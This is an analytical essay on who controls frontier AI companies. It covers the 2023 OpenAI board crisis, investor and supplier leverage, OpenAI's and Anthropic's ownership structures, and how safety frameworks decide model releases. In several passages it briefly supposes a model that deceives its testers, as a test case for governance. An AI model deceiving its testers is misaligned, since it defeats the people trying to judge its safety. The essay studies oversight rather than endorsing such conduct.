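Altman, Brockman and Microsoft spent the weekend negotiating with the four remaining directors, Fortune (2023) reported. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Murati had already used her authority as interim chief executive to rehire him, and she told him that D'Angelo knew. D'Angelo sought a compromise on the board's membership, but Altman wrote that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had rejected one version. When Altman asked which way things were going, Murati replied, "Sam this is very bad." The directors wanted a new chief executive in place that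 night and chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Murati told Nadella that she would not put her name to the board's statement defending Altman's dismissal.

Nadella announced late that night that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new research team (Fortune, 2023). According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft had already finished the legal work, within 24 hours of the dismissal, for a subsidiary that could hire them and a large part of OpenAI's staff.

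On Monday, November 20, OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, three days after the dismissal he had helped bring about. He later said he changed sides "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed."

The talks then turned to who would sit on the next board. Altman testified that he had been willing to "run back into the burning building" only if the old directors left and the new ones "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). On Tuesday he asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of possible directors. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 candidates and vetoed at least two, but he described their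 input as suggestions.

The two sides reached a deal that night. Altman returned as chief executive, without a board seat for the time being, and agreed to an internal investigation. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

### Why almost everyone signed

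On Monday morning the journalist Kara Swisher counted 505 signatures on the letter, out of about 700 employees. By that evening 738 of about 770 had signed, or 96%, and the total eventually passed 750. Sutskever, who knew the staff well, had expected them not to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal.

He may have been less wrong about their feelings than the count suggests. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that a near-unanimous crowd can form among people with very mixed views. His model gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will.

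Suppose there are 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and those two are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 have joined, including the person with threshold 99, who would not have joined until everyone else had.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still start, but nobody would join a group of one, and the crowd would stop growing. Let F(*x*) be the number of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. The crowd grows from *x* to F(*x*) at each step and stops when the two are equal. In the original crowd, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2 and so on up to F(99) = 100, while in the altered one, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1.

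A reporter who saw only the results would describe an outraged crowd in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both. Similarly, we can't infer from the 738 signatures at OpenAI how many people cared deeply about Altman, and a small change early on might have led to a very different letter.

Granovetter also considered what happens when some people influence the crowd more than others. If the first person in the altered crowd counts as two people, the two people with threshold 2 both join, which brings in those with thresholds of 3 and 4, and the whole crowd follows. Murati's signature probably carried extra weight in this way, because she was the board's own choice as interim chief executive, and by signing first she showed everyone below her that it was safe to sign. Sutskever's name would have had a similar effect on anyone who thought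 he knew something damning about Altman.

Microsoft's offer lowered the thresholds themselves. An employee who signs an ultimatum risks losing their job and their shares if it fails, but the risk shrinks as more colleagues sign, because a company can't punish everyone. Say that an employee expects to lose *c* by signing alone, and that this falls steadily to zero as the number of signatures, *n*, approaches the total staff, *N*. The employee also gains *b* from signing, by improving Altman's chances and by standing with colleagues. They will sign once

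*b* ≥ *c*(1 − *n*/*N*), or equivalently *n* ≥ *N*(1 − *b*/*c*).

With invented figures of 770 employees, *c* = $1 million and *b* = $100,000, this employee waits for 693 signatures before signing. If another company promises a similar job and replaces most of the employee's shares, *c* might fall to $200,000, which would lower the threshold to 385. If *c* falls to $100,000 or less, the employee will sign even if nobody else has.

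The real sums were much larger. Nadella testified that Microsoft had estimated it would cost nearly $25 billion to hire Altman, his team and many of OpenAI's employees while matching their pay and shares. In texts from that week, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, put the cost of replacing the shares at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. Divided among 770 people, $25 billion is more than $32 million each, though some held far more than others.

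Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back at OpenAI. The venture firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer, in which staff could sell shares to investors, at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, because few investors would pay that much for a company without its leader or most of its researchers. The sale went ahead only after he returned.

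In the formula, the tender offer raises *b* while Microsoft's offer lowers *c*. If *c* stays at $1 million and *b* rises to $500,000, the threshold is again 385. We therefore can't infer from the number of signatures which offer mattered more, or how much either mattered compared with loyalty. Many employees liked Altman, had helped build the company with him, and had heard no good reason for his removal.

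Signing the letter also committed staff to less than resigning would have. In the end, they didn't have to move to Microsoft, and Nadella didn't have to spend $25 billion. Some of the people who signed would surely have stayed if the board had held out, because leaving meant giving up a working research organization for one that existed only on paper. The directors had to guess how many. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". The letter would have had no force if that had been true of all four, but it was plainly untrue of Sutskever.

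### Safety, candour or a botched dismissal

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the board's decision to fire Altman, and described a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). None of the main witnesses described a model that the board was trying to hold back. The testimony therefore gives little support to what many people outside OpenAI assumed at the time, that the directors had seen something frightening in the company's research and tried to stop it.

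Safety did come up in the directors' complaints, mostly as something that Altman had failed to tell them the truth about. In her deposition McCauley agreed with a lawyer's description of six incidents that had contributed to the decision:

- Altman had dragged his feet over adding a safety expert to the board.
- He had said that a safety committee, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.
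- He had not told the board about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the committee's review.
- He had not told the board before releasing ChatGPT. Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter.
- He had claimed that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board, which McCauley denied saying.
- He had claimed that the legal department saw no need for a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo.

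Three of the six concern safety reviews and a fourth concerns a safety appointment, but in nearly all six the complaint is that Altman gave the directors false information or none. Safety and honesty are hard to separate here because part-time directors can't test a model themselves. If they can't believe what the chief executive tells them about the tests, they can't oversee safety, even if every model so far has been harmless. McCauley said that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", at a time when she expected the stakes to rise.

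Altman denied that he had been dishonest and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to California Insider, adding that he felt bad about the misunderstandings. Some of the episodes could have innocent explanations on their own. A busy chief executive may misremember which of three features a committee approved, and OpenAI's leaders did not expect ChatGPT to become a sensation. The whole list is harder to explain that way, particularly since Murati and Sutskever worked with him daily and reached the same conclusion as the directors. However, their accounts were not independent, because Sutskever's memo relied heavily on what Murati had given him.

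After the crisis, the new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also faulted the old board for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

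This mostly supports the reading that the dispute was about candour. But the finding that safety was not the cause is less decisive than it sounds, because a director who distrusts the chief executive's account of a safety review has a complaint about both candour and safety. OpenAI also never released the full report. Shivon Zilis, one of the directors who had left earlier in 2023, testified that her main concern about the aftermath was that the firm, in her view, had not told the public what really happened. McCauley had doubts about Taylor, one of the two new directors overseeing the investigation, because he had long known Altman. Sutskever saw no reason to question either director's independence.

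Nearly everyone agreed that the directors had handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever said that they had rushed, lacked experience and accepted poor legal advice. Nadella called it "amateur city" and said that he never got a clear account of what Altman had done. The poor execution may help explain why the directors failed, though not why they wanted Altman gone. They told employees and investors almost nothing, so the explanation those groups heard came from Altman's supporters.

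The directors moved quickly and secretly because they believed Altman would outmanoeuvre them if he had any warning. Later events suggest they were right about his skill. But if a dismissal can succeed only when it is kept secret from its target, it will also surprise everyone whose support the board needs afterwards. The directors might have done better to win over one or two more executives first, or to get Murati's public commitment before they voted, though either step would have risked discovery and the loss of their majority.

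### Legal power without the means to use it

The directors never lost formal control. After Sutskever signed the letter, the other three were still a majority of the four-member board and could have kept Altman out for as long as they liked. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert on nonprofits, testified that a board may properly fire a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired, also found that the dismissal was within the board's powers.

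Some people at the company questioned the directors' right to stay on. In December 2023, Toner accused OpenAI of an "intimidation tactic" (Fortune, 2023). She said a company lawyer had told the directors that they would be breaching their duties if they stayed and the company collapsed. She thought the lawyer was wrong about those duties because the mission came before the company, and the 2018 term sheet supports her view.

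But winning the legal argument would not have stopped employees from leaving. The directors controlled the chief executive's job, the charity's assets and the company's name, but the value of these depended on a few hundred people who could leave and on computing power from Microsoft. Zilis recalled Nadella describing Microsoft's position around that time as "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying. Microsoft had no vote on the board, yet its executives discussed who should sit on the next one. During the crisis, the job offer alone gave Nadella a great deal of influence, apart from any that Microsoft's contracts as a supplier provided.

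Bendor and Hammond thought that outside allies and private knowledge could force a boss to bargain, and both mattered here. Altman had Nadella as an ally, and Murati knew what was in the file. OpenAI's directors had no ally as powerful as Nadella and no way to find out for themselves what was happening inside the company.

The crisis also tests Karnofsky's advice to warn investors and staff early that the mission might come before their money. OpenAI had given its investors that warning in writing, but it doesn't seem to have made much difference once the loss was close and somebody was offering a way to avoid it. Such a warning may help only if the people who receive it believe that the eventual decision serves the mission, and the directors gave them little reason to believe this.

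This case shows that a board with the legal right to dismiss a chief executive can't always do so, but a single case can't establish how often such a dismissal would fail. Almost everything that could have worked against the board was present at once: a popular chief executive, an unexplained decision, a pending share sale, a wavering interim leader and a rich partner ready to hire the entire staff. Nobody can rerun the week with one of these removed to see whether the outcome would change. In Granovetter's model, changing one person's threshold for signing can change the total from one signature to a hundred, so even a very lopsided result may have been close to going the other way.

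This case is also an imperfect guide to the decisions in the safety plans, because the staff rebelled against the removal of a person. They might react differently if a board delayed a model for six months, told them what the tests had found and left the chief executive in place. A delay would still cost them money, and a competitor could still offer them jobs, but they would have no ousted leader to rally around. But a chief executive who opposed the delay could start the same process by threatening to leave. The directors would then have to consider whether they could keep their seats if the staff signed another letter.

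Altman got much of what he had asked for in a new board. He regained his board seat in March 2024, when OpenAI announced the results of the WilmerHale review. Sutskever left the company that May and Murati in September. OpenAI later restructured, and by the time of the trial Altman was running both the for-profit company and the charity that is supposed to oversee it. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he would be able to fire himself if he stepped out of line, Altman said he had "no present intent of doing so."

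## What investors, cloud suppliers and share structures control

Microsoft's job offer to OpenAI's staff in November 2023 affected the company within days, but investors and suppliers usually influence a frontier AI company more slowly. They do so through the conditions they put on funding, the computing power they sell, the board seats and consent rights they negotiate, and the share price, which affects the value of employees' shares.

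### How money reaches a decision

An investor who promises money in stages can make the later stages depend on what the company does. In spring 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not reorganized its for-profit arm by the end of the year. SoftBank could influence this decision without giving OpenAI's executives orders, because anyone at OpenAI who favoured the reorganization could warn colleagues who didn't that the company might lose up to $20 billion in funding.

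Amazon's investment in Anthropic may work in a similar way. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a profile from a marketplace for private-company shares, Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, part of which depends on milestones. A revenue target would encourage haste, but a security target might discourage it.

A cloud supplier could in theory refuse to deliver computing power, but long contracts probably matter more from day to day, because a company that postpones a model still has to pay for the chips it reserved. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft gave up its exclusivity as OpenAI's supplier. The deal made OpenAI freer to buy from other suppliers, but OpenAI can pay for the Azure services only if its revenue keeps growing.

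Board seats give investors a more direct say. Under Anthropic's charter as it stood before the share sale, investors with voting preferred shares chose one of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Under an earlier charter, Anthropic also needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board on certain matters listed in a secret agreement. A bare majority falls just short of 61% on a board of five (three votes, or 60%) and on a board of seven (four votes, or 57%). On those matters, a bare majority without the investors' director therefore needed either that director's approval or one more vote.

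The fourth lever is the shares that employees own. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, almost six times the valuation in the sale that Altman's dismissal had put in doubt. Suppose an employee holds $5 million in shares and expects a delayed model to cut the share price by 10%. That employee expects to lose $500,000 and so has a financial reason to oppose the delay, even if no investor speaks to them. An employee who expects a rushed release to end in a scandal has the same kind of reason to support the delay.

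### OpenAI's conversion in October 2025

Since 2019, OpenAI had run its for-profit subsidiary as a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of their money, 100 times for the earliest, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Later investors wanted ordinary, uncapped shares. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI failed to convert to that structure within two years. SoftBank's terms then moved the effective deadline to the end of 2025.

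OpenAI wanted to become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Two state attorneys general had authority to oppose it. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, had that authority because the nonprofit is a Delaware charity, and state law makes her the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state.

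Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to examine the terms. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). By then it had given up the idea of removing the nonprofit from control, after what the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls "engagement and prompting" by the two officials.

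SoftBank's condition pushed OpenAI toward a conversion, but its deadline probably also strengthened the attorneys general, who wanted that conversion to protect the charity. If a court fight had merely lasted past December, OpenAI could have lost $20 billion of funding, so it had good reason to settle.

OpenAI's restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. Microsoft received 27% of the new company, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025), and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26%. The foundation's power comes from a special class of shares rather than the size of its stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, these shares give the foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs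 the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or, with some exceptions, create new shares that carry a vote on directors.

The foundation also kept the power, through its Safety and Security Committee, to halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. When the company's directors deal with safety or security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who must balance the two.

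These powers have weaknesses. The two boards can consist largely of the same people, because only two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, had to be off the company's board within a year of the deal. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control is "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal looks like an attempt to do so, but its failure does little to show that the foundation has control.

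The foundation may also give up its special shares if its own board decides to. It must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, so he has time to go to court, but he cannot veto the change. A future board would still have an advantage over the directors of 2023, because OpenAI has made written commitments to two state officials. Directors who enforced those commitments would have powerful allies outside the company, although neither official could stop the researchers from leaving.

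### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the special share they hold, which let them elect a few directors at first and more later, and they now elect a majority.

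Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026, to sell shares to the public, and trading began on November 19. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other shareholders | At most 49.9% of the general shareholder vote |
| F | A holding company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the directors the trust doesn't choose |
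| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The share of votes held by Anthropic's seven founders far exceeds their financial stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that each founder holds about 240 million shares, and that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. Those figures imply a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so the founders together own about a tenth of the company. If they keep their promise to give away 80% of their holdings, they will own about 2% and still cast 50.1% of the vote. They lose that majority only when fewer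 than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

The rule for disagreements among the seven founders could matter more than the percentage. If most of them can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes split the same way as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders want to reject a takeover offer for safety reasons, three want to accept it, and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes favour the offer, so do 60% of the founders' votes, and the offer wins the shareholder vote. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described the founders' votes as protection from outside shareholder pressure, but that protection depends on at least four founders agreeing.

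The trust can choose the people who oversee management but can't give management orders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing explicitly denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The four current trustees are the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the trust better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). That seems fair given the trustees' backgrounds, although the physicist advises the government on national security.

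Mowshowitz also concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. A coalition like the one that brought Altman back therefore has a legal route at Anthropic, and might win without threatening to leave. But the founders need the employees' votes to overrule the trust, so employees who sided with the trustees could block them.

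Public shareholders can't outvote any of these groups, but they can sell their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to the public might lead some investors to pay less for the stock. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic will probably spend its first years on the market asking for patience while it burns billions of dollars. A low share price would make it more expensive to raise money and shrink the staff's savings, which would put pressure on the founders.

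Amazon and Google can't vote either, but Anthropic depends on suppliers for chips and has committed to huge future purchases. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) counted $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz put all computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. After Anthropic updated its filing on November 2, Fortune reported about $895 billion in total future spending, mostly for the same purposes. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue, so Anthropic will have to grow quickly or renegotiate them.

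### Who would win an argument over a delay

Suppose again that testers find a new model deceives them, and somebody proposes holding it back for six months. OpenAI's rules favour the delay more clearly than Anthropic's do. Kolter's committee could order it without the chief executive's consent, and the company's directors couldn't lawfully use lost sales as a reason to reject it. The company might still argue that the deception is a product quality problem and falls outside "safety and security". The rules would also be less help in a dispute over how many chips safety researchers should get, because that is easier to describe as an ordinary budget decision.

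At Anthropic, the same proposal would go to management and then, if necessary, to a board whose members were mostly chosen by the trust. The directors may put safety first, but they have to balance it against profit, and no rule sets how much weight each deserves. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) cites experts who say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. If the directors refused to delay the model, the trust could replace its own appointees, but that would take time and might not change the decision.

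Google DeepMind has no comparable structure. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, turned down its founders' requests for more legal independence, and merged it with Google's other main AI group in 2023. It is now a unit of Alphabet, Google's listed parent company. Outsiders can't buy shares in the unit alone, and no foundation or trust appoints its leaders. Alphabet's two founders hold just over half of its votes.

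| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a release | Management, the board, or the foundation's safety committee | Management or the board | The unit's managers or Alphabet |
| Replace directors | The foundation | The trust for a majority, normally the founders for the rest | Alphabet's shareholders |
| Sell the business | The board, with the foundation's approval | The board and normally the founders, each with a veto | Alphabet |
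| Reduce a computing contract | The company, if suppliers agree | The company, if suppliers agree | Mostly Alphabet, which designs its own AI chips |

Alphabet could afford to delay a model more easily than its rivals, because most of its revenue comes from advertising. Its directors also have more legal freedom to do so than people sometimes assume. Courts rarely second-guess an ordinary company's decision to postpone a product, since the directors can say that a faulty one would cost more later. Directors have less freedom when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 even if they thought he was the wrong owner, and that a public benefit charter is meant to avoid this.

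Google DeepMind therefore comes closest to the single decision-maker that the safety plans assume, but Alphabet makes the decisions. If DeepMind's researchers disagreed with Alphabet's chief executive about a delay, they could argue or resign, but they could not appeal to an outside body.

### Whether competition makes these arrangements irrelevant

Some critics of AI companies think these governance arrangements matter little. Staying at the frontier costs tens of billions of dollars a year, and only large investors and technology companies can supply that much. The critics expect these funders to back whoever promises the best return. A company that gave up revenue for safety would struggle to raise money, buy chips and keep its researchers, so it would fall behind and a less careful rival would replace it. The companies still at the frontier would all pursue profit, whoever sat on their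 boards.

The economist Armen Alchian argued more generally in 1950 that competition could make the surviving firms look as though they were maximizing profit even if nobody inside them was trying to. If this is true of AI companies, a planner can safely treat a company as one agent, but its objective would be profit rather than Magma's goal of reducing the risks.

Considerable evidence supports this view. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have different structures, yet all three keep releasing stronger models in quick succession. Google showed its chatbot LaMDA in May 2021 and kept it from general release for more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public less than four months later. OpenAI removed its cap on profits once investors had made enough money conditional on its removal. Anthropic has the most elaborate safeguards,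 but Mowshowitz concluded from its filing that it will not slow down on its own. He also read the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its AI research.

However, companies have sometimes given up revenue. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. A few months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and became the market leader. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under Chinese control and estimated the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. Early in 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The refusal put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million and business from other government contractors.

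These three cases show that competition leaves some room for choice, but none involved a company knowingly giving up its place at the frontier, which Clymer's plan might eventually require. The last two sums were small for a company of Anthropic's size, and a reputation for principle can attract staff and customers. The 2022 decision may have cost far more, but Anthropic couldn't have known that then.

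Alchian's own argument explains why. A firm needs to make enough money to survive, not as much as possible, so a company with money to spare can make a costly decision, at least for a while. Suppose a six-month delay would cost Anthropic a quarter of its revenue for that period. At the third quarter's rate, this comes to about $8.4 billion, or 6% of its cash, which it could plainly survive. But if it had to pay the $895 billion in equal parts over ten years, it would owe almost $90 billion a year, against annual revenue of about $67 billion. A delay that permanently slowed its growth would be much harder to survive, and new commitments make that harder still.

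The behavior of investors and founders is also weak evidence against the argument. If competition already forced every company to chase profit, SoftBank would have had less reason to attach a condition to its money, and Anthropic's founders would have had less reason to want 50.1% of the vote. But founders of ordinary companies also like to keep control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

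Directors who care only about profit can still disagree about what is profitable. If releasing the deceptive model on time could cause an accident that costs the company $100 billion, the $8.4 billion delay is worthwhile only if the chance of the accident is above 8.4%. A director who puts the chance at 5% will vote to release the model, while one who puts it at 15% will vote to wait.

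## Who decides inside a company whether a model is released

Few releases reach the board, where directors who disagree about the odds of an accident can settle the matter by vote. People lower in the company make most of the decisions under a safety framework, which is the company's published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared early frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies set conditions for halting work on a model if their safeguards fell short. They mostly said they intended to explore oversight by boards or outsiders.

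Public debate about these frameworks tends to focus on the tests, but in a divided company it matters just as much whether the model is held or released when someone in the procedure does nothing.

### How a model gets through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do serious harm before it is released.

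At OpenAI, staff run automated tests on each covered model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, what protections exist and how much risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

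A model should not be released without a report and a decision from leadership, so the release waits if either is missing. Inaction by the advisory group does not delay a release, because under the framework the group can't "filibuster" and leadership may decide without it. If the group's members can't agree, or want another month, the chief executive can release the model anyway. The chief executive or a designate also appoints the members, for one-year terms, and picks the chair. If the board does nothing, the release goes ahead. This arrangement is close to the case of a dominant chief executive in the earlier veto calculation.

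Before any of this begins, a release has to fall under the framework, which covers only releases with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that an existing Safeguards Report doesn't already address. The advisory group settles unclear cases, but only if someone notices that a case is unclear. If a product team honestly considers an update minor, it won't refer the update to the group, and the update will ship.

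Earlier sections used the example of a model that deceives its testers. OpenAI lists deception under "Undermining Safeguards", one of several research categories that have no release threshold of their own. A finding of deception counts only if the model is also rated High or Critical in hacking, weapons or AI research, in which case the safeguards must work despite the deception. OpenAI has treated some of its models as High in hacking since February 2026, so its strongest models now meet that condition. A weaker model that lied to its testers could still be cleared for release under the framework, although another OpenAI policy might stop it.

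### The procedures at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff test the model and write up the risks, and colleagues from other teams look for weaknesses in their reasoning. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post Jared Kaplan took on in October 2024, then decide together whether to release the model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive information about these decisions, but a release does not need approval from either.

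Requiring both Amodei and Kaplan to decide may add little as a check. Tsebelis's reasoning implies that a second veto player constrains decisions little when the two hold much the same views. Amodei and Kaplan have worked together for years, and both are among the seven founders who hold the majority of shareholder votes.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. General release has to wait until an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the argument adequate. The February 2025 version lists two councils in Google DeepMind and one in Google as examples, with "and/or" between them. Outsiders therefore can't tell which council must approve the safety case or whose decision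 stands if two disagree.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model and report | Staff | Staff | Staff | Delay, provided someone has noticed that the framework applies |
| Recommend | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers | No named body | At OpenAI, leadership can release anyway |
| Decide | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One of several councils | Delay |
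| Overrule | The board, or the foundation's safety committee | The board | Alphabet's management | The release goes ahead |
| Amend the framework | Chief executive or a designate, with the advisory group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the trust | No named body | The old rules stay |

The companies differ most in who can change the rules for releasing a model. At OpenAI, the person who decides on releases can also change those rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, but the changes need a board vote.

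### What happened when there was a launch date

The earliest recorded breach predates all of these frameworks. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without waiting for approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. OpenAI's directors later held the test against Altman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024, and Microsoft first denied it and then confirmed it.

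According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), one director learned about the test from an employee who stopped them on the way out of a board meeting. The joint board had a formal veto, but Microsoft already had the model and the users, and could start the test without anyone else's help.

A fixed launch date can weaken a safety procedure even when everybody follows it. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o before its release that May, and that colleagues had sent out invitations to the launch party before the results were in. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch was stressful for its teams. There is no sign that GPT-4o had the dangers the tests were meant to detect. Still, testing that must end on a set date finds less than testing that continues until the testers are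 satisfied, and both count as complete under the framework.

Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public in March 2025 and published its safety document about three weeks later. The company explained that the release was experimental. That explanation resembles the reasoning of the imaginary product group that didn't count a trial with forty customers as a release.

In May 2025, Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 and couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons, so it adopted its stricter set of safeguards as a precaution. Eight days before the release, it narrowed the security part of those safeguards, which no longer promised protection against certain sophisticated attackers among its own employees. Anthropic published the change and had a reasonable case that few companies could stop such people. But because the change came before the standard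 took effect, the release couldn't violate the original version.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to stop

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was best known for promising that if the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would stop training or releasing them until the safeguards caught up. The promise applied mostly regardless of what rivals did. Of all the commitments real companies had made, it came closest to Magma's ability to hold a system back.

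Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying a model only if it believes that the risk of catastrophe is significant and that it has a significant lead over its competitors, and only for as long as it has that lead. Otherwise, it aims to be at least as careful as they are. The new version lists what Anthropic will do alone separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves many of the toughest safeguards to the second list. Anthropic must now also publish regular risk reports, get outside reviews of them in some circumstances, and publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as targets it may miss.

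The board approved the change, as the policy's amendment rule required. Under the same rule, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has a right to be consulted but no veto. In the same week, Anthropic's leaders were refusing the Pentagon's demand to drop two restrictions on the use of its models. They could still keep an expensive commitment, but had decided that the one they gave up in the policy change was no longer worth keeping.

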